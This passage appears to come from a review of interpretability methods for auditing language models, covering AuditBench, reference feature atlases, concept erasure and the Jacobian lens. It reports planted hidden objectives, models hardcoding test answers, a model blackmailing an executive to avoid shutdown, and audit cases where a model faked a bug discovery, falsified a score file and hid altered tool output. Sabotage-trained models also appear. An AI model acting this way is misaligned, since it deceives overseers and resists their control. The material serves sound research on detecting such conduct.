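| Completing answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool's lead depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training format. The helper-based tools gave much smaller gains on models trained on conversations, and these largely disappeared when the models had stronger secrecy training. A real model's unwanted behaviour may not come from documents that describe it, so 58% is probably too high an estimate for a real audit.

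Five of the tools use the model's activations. One is an SAE. Two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other along a direction computed from answers that begin like a confession. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to activations from a middle layer to see which next tokens already score highest there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activation vectors in words. The table compares the five tools' average success with that of chat alone.

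| How the target learned the behaviour | Secrecy training | Change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The average in the first row includes steering towards honesty, which was 11 points worse than chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best overall. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the four groups.

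Even the gain in the first row may be somewhat too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six from that row. All 12 had the weaker secrecy training. In the hardest group, which combines conversations with stronger secrecy training, nine of the 12 additional tools made the investigator worse, and none improved it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

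The SAE helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, the investigator succeeded in eight, after seeing latents for AI governance and criticism of government and asking about AI policy. The researchers chose this case to show an SAE helping, and the model was among those they had used to tune the SAE's filter. Other tools did better than the SAE on this model, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 for plain-text continuation with the helper.

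In another case, the investigator didn't use good evidence from the SAE. When the target model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE showed a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never looked for the cheating. The label is on the right topic, but it also fits many harmless behaviours.

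Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They had also tested the tools without an investigator, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained strong evidence for the true behaviour. That judge already knew the behaviour, whereas an investigator has to think of it first, which is much harder. The same problem occurs with evidence from conversations. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it reported flattery instead.

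The investigator also never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. An unreliable tool can therefore be worse than no tool, even if some of its output is correct.

The poor result for SAEs applies to a fairly restricted way of using them:

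- The SAE came from Goodfire, which had built it for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model. A behaviour added by later training might have no latent of its own.
- It covered one layer and 50 fixed prompts. The investigator couldn't apply it to a conversation that looked suspicious.
- The tool considered only the 50 most active latents at each token, although activation is a poor guide to a latent's influence on the output.
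- A language model then removed latents that seemed merely syntactic, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. This reduced noise but could also have removed a clue.

The investigator also received the SAE's published labels, which can be wrong in the ways that Ronge and colleagues found. A more capable investigator with freer access to the SAE might do better. But hidden behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find in the activations than behaviours that arise gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow training leaves readable traces, and that an agent could identify the subject of the training much better by comparing activations from before and after it than by prompting. None of the AuditBench tools makes this comparison. It requires a copy of the model without the hidden behaviour, which an auditor may not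 have.

### Comparing a new model with a panel of others

When there is no clean copy, an auditor could compare the model with other companies' models instead. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a way to do this. Their method also saves work, because auditors need to interpret most of the latents only once:

1. Run the same texts through several reference models and train one shared list of latents, the atlas, on all their activations, with a separate decoder for each model.
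2. For a new model, keep the atlas fixed and fit only a new decoder.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the new model's activations. If a vector is (3, 4, 2) and the atlas rebuilds it as (3, 4, 0), the remainder is (0, 0, 2).
4. Train a second, smaller SAE on these remainders. Its latents describe what the reference models could not account for.

Wu and Che used five models with seven to nine billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the missing model as the new one. They trained three odd objectives into each of these two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert or defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. When they ranked the latents of the second SAE, a latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder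 trained on a pair of models.

Wu and Che's test shows that the method isolates a known behaviour in a single latent, but not that it would lead an auditor to an unknown one. They ranked the latents by comparing answers that displayed the planted objective with answers that didn't. An investigator in AuditBench doesn't start with such answers, and anyone who has them can learn about the dessert brand by reading them.

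Wu and Che also tested whether the model uses the directions by steering it against six of them. This reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of relevant answers to none. The rate on unrelated prompts was zero both before and during steering, so that comparison couldn't reveal any damage. They acknowledge that steering can make answers generic, which could also explain why the answers stopped mentioning the dessert.

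The reconstruction is also incomplete. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen, so the remainder contains much more than what is unique to each model. If every reference model has the same fault, the atlas represents it as normal, so an auditor looking for an industry-wide problem would have to examine the atlas itself.

Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. In Qwen's remainder they found latents for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Steering against these latents reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and its law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. It had essentially no effect on answers about mathematics, recipes and other unrelated topics. All four reference models came from Western developers,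 and Wu and Che point out that a panel with models more like Qwen might have absorbed the same latents into the atlas.

### Checking whether an image model has lost a concept

Auditors of edited models do have the original for comparison. Developers sometimes try to erase a concept from an image generator, such as nudity or a copyrighted character, and the usual test is whether the concept still appears in its pictures. But a model may stop drawing cats when asked and still be able to draw them. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use SAEs to investigate this possibility in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

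1. Collect prompts for which the original model draws a cat and the edited model doesn't. Pair each with a prompt that differs only in the animal, such as a dog.
2. Find the three places in the network where the original model's activations respond most to the difference.
3. Train an SAE at each place, using only the original model's activations.
4. Run both models through the SAEs. At each place, pick the ten latents that distinguish cats well in the original model but much less in the edited one.
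5. Add these latents' directions to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, at the strengths they had in the original. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen latents.

Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, of which 67 could be tested. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it in a significantly larger share of pictures than with random latents, and the difference was at least 20 percentage points. The concept returned in 40 of the 67 cases. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but artistic styles and copyrighted material in only 14 of 39.

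These totals are too high, because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the places in step 2 and counted a success under either. Counted separately, the rules gave 22 and 37 successes. The researchers had also seen some test results before they settled parts of the method, and they call the comparison exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and made new pictures for one erasure of cats, the detector found a cat in seven of the 48, against none with random latents. That is about 15%, compared with 76% in the original test, and falls short of their own standard for recovery. A trial on a newer image model gave 11 of 48 against eight.

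Detectors can also mistake cat fur for a cat, so three people judged a sample of pictures from the cat experiment. In 10 of 20 pictures, they recognised a cat in the scene the prompt had asked for, compared with 1 of 20 for random latents. The effect is therefore real in this case, but weaker than the first results suggested.

A recovered cat still doesn't show that the edited model had kept the concept. The added direction comes from the original model and carries information about cats, and it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model may therefore have lost its own representation of cats and drawn a cat from the information the researchers supplied. The test shows whether the rest of the network still responds to the direction, but Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the model retains.

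The SAE was useful for choosing directions but was not always the best method. Under the better of the two rules, its directions brought back the concept in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 20% for a difference of means. For artistic styles, the difference of means did better, with 37% compared with 24% for the SAE. An auditor who tried only the SAE would have overestimated how thoroughly some styles had been removed.

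### Directions that come with a word attached

SAE latents need labels, which may be wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) derives directions that already have labels. Each direction corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary and indicates how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that token, now or later.

To find these directions, they calculate how a small change in the activations of one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. The result depends on the prompt, so they average it over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a push of size 0.1 along some direction raises the score for "fake" by 0.05 in one prompt and by 0.03 in another. The average effect is 0.4 per unit. In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is a matrix

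J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and h_final the one at the last layer. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction per token. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects.

Reading an activation then requires only projecting it onto these directions and rescaling. An auditor looks at the highest-ranked words at each layer and token.

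Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words just before the model's answers, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

This test was not blind either, because the researchers knew which two words to look for. The words appeared among ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know them in advance would have had to notice them, which is easier with a normal model for comparison. The same applies to a second model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, Gurnee and colleagues counted words from a fixed list that included "fake", "trick" and "secretly". These words were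 common in the cheating model and almost absent from a normal one. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

The researchers also tested whether a model uses these directions. In a well-known test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. An auditor who relied on the unmodified runs would have concluded that the model never attempts blackmail in this scenario.

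The J-lens gives auditors another set of directions without requiring labelled examples or a trained SAE, but it covers only part of what a model represents. After excluding latents that mainly produce the next word, Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of SAE latents in any layer line up with a few of these directions. In one experiment, sentences in the past tense strongly activated a linear probe for tense, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking, so an auditor who used only the lens would have missed a property that the model plainly encodes.

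A word can also appear in the readout without the property it names. When the prompt told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's readout, but a probe for real Python code barely changed. So "fake" in a readout might refer to a lie the model is telling, a lie it has read, or a test it has recognised. The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and a list of words doesn't show how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not involve these directions. Outside researchers have begun to try the method, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

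### What developers report from their own audits

Anthropic has published examples of the J-lens applied to its own release audits. They are self-reported, and outsiders can't repeat them because the models' weights are not public. Gurnee and colleagues describe four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

- The model failed to find a bug in a program, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as it changed course, and "fake" as it began to describe the insertion.
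- Asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while it typed the false values.
- It replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention the change. "Hiding" and "secret" appeared around the call to the tool.
- It had another agent approve its own action and treated this as approval from a person. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

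In all four cases, an auditor could see the misconduct in the full record of what the model did. The lens adds evidence that the model represented the act as deceptive, which helps distinguish deception from an honest mistake. These cases don't show how often the lens would find misconduct that the record doesn't reveal, or how often such words appear when nothing is wrong.

An example from Claude Opus 4.5 comes closer to showing something absent from the model's output. In an incident discussed in the Opus 4.5 system card, an automated auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. Its answer alone doesn't explain why. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which supports one explanation, that the model took them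 for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves.

Anthropic has also tested its release audit as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and raised no alarm about two harmless models. This is encouraging for detecting unconcealed sabotage, but five models are a small sample, and AuditBench shows that audits are much harder when models have been trained not to confess. Because the test evaluated the whole procedure, it also doesn't establish how much any internal feature contributed.
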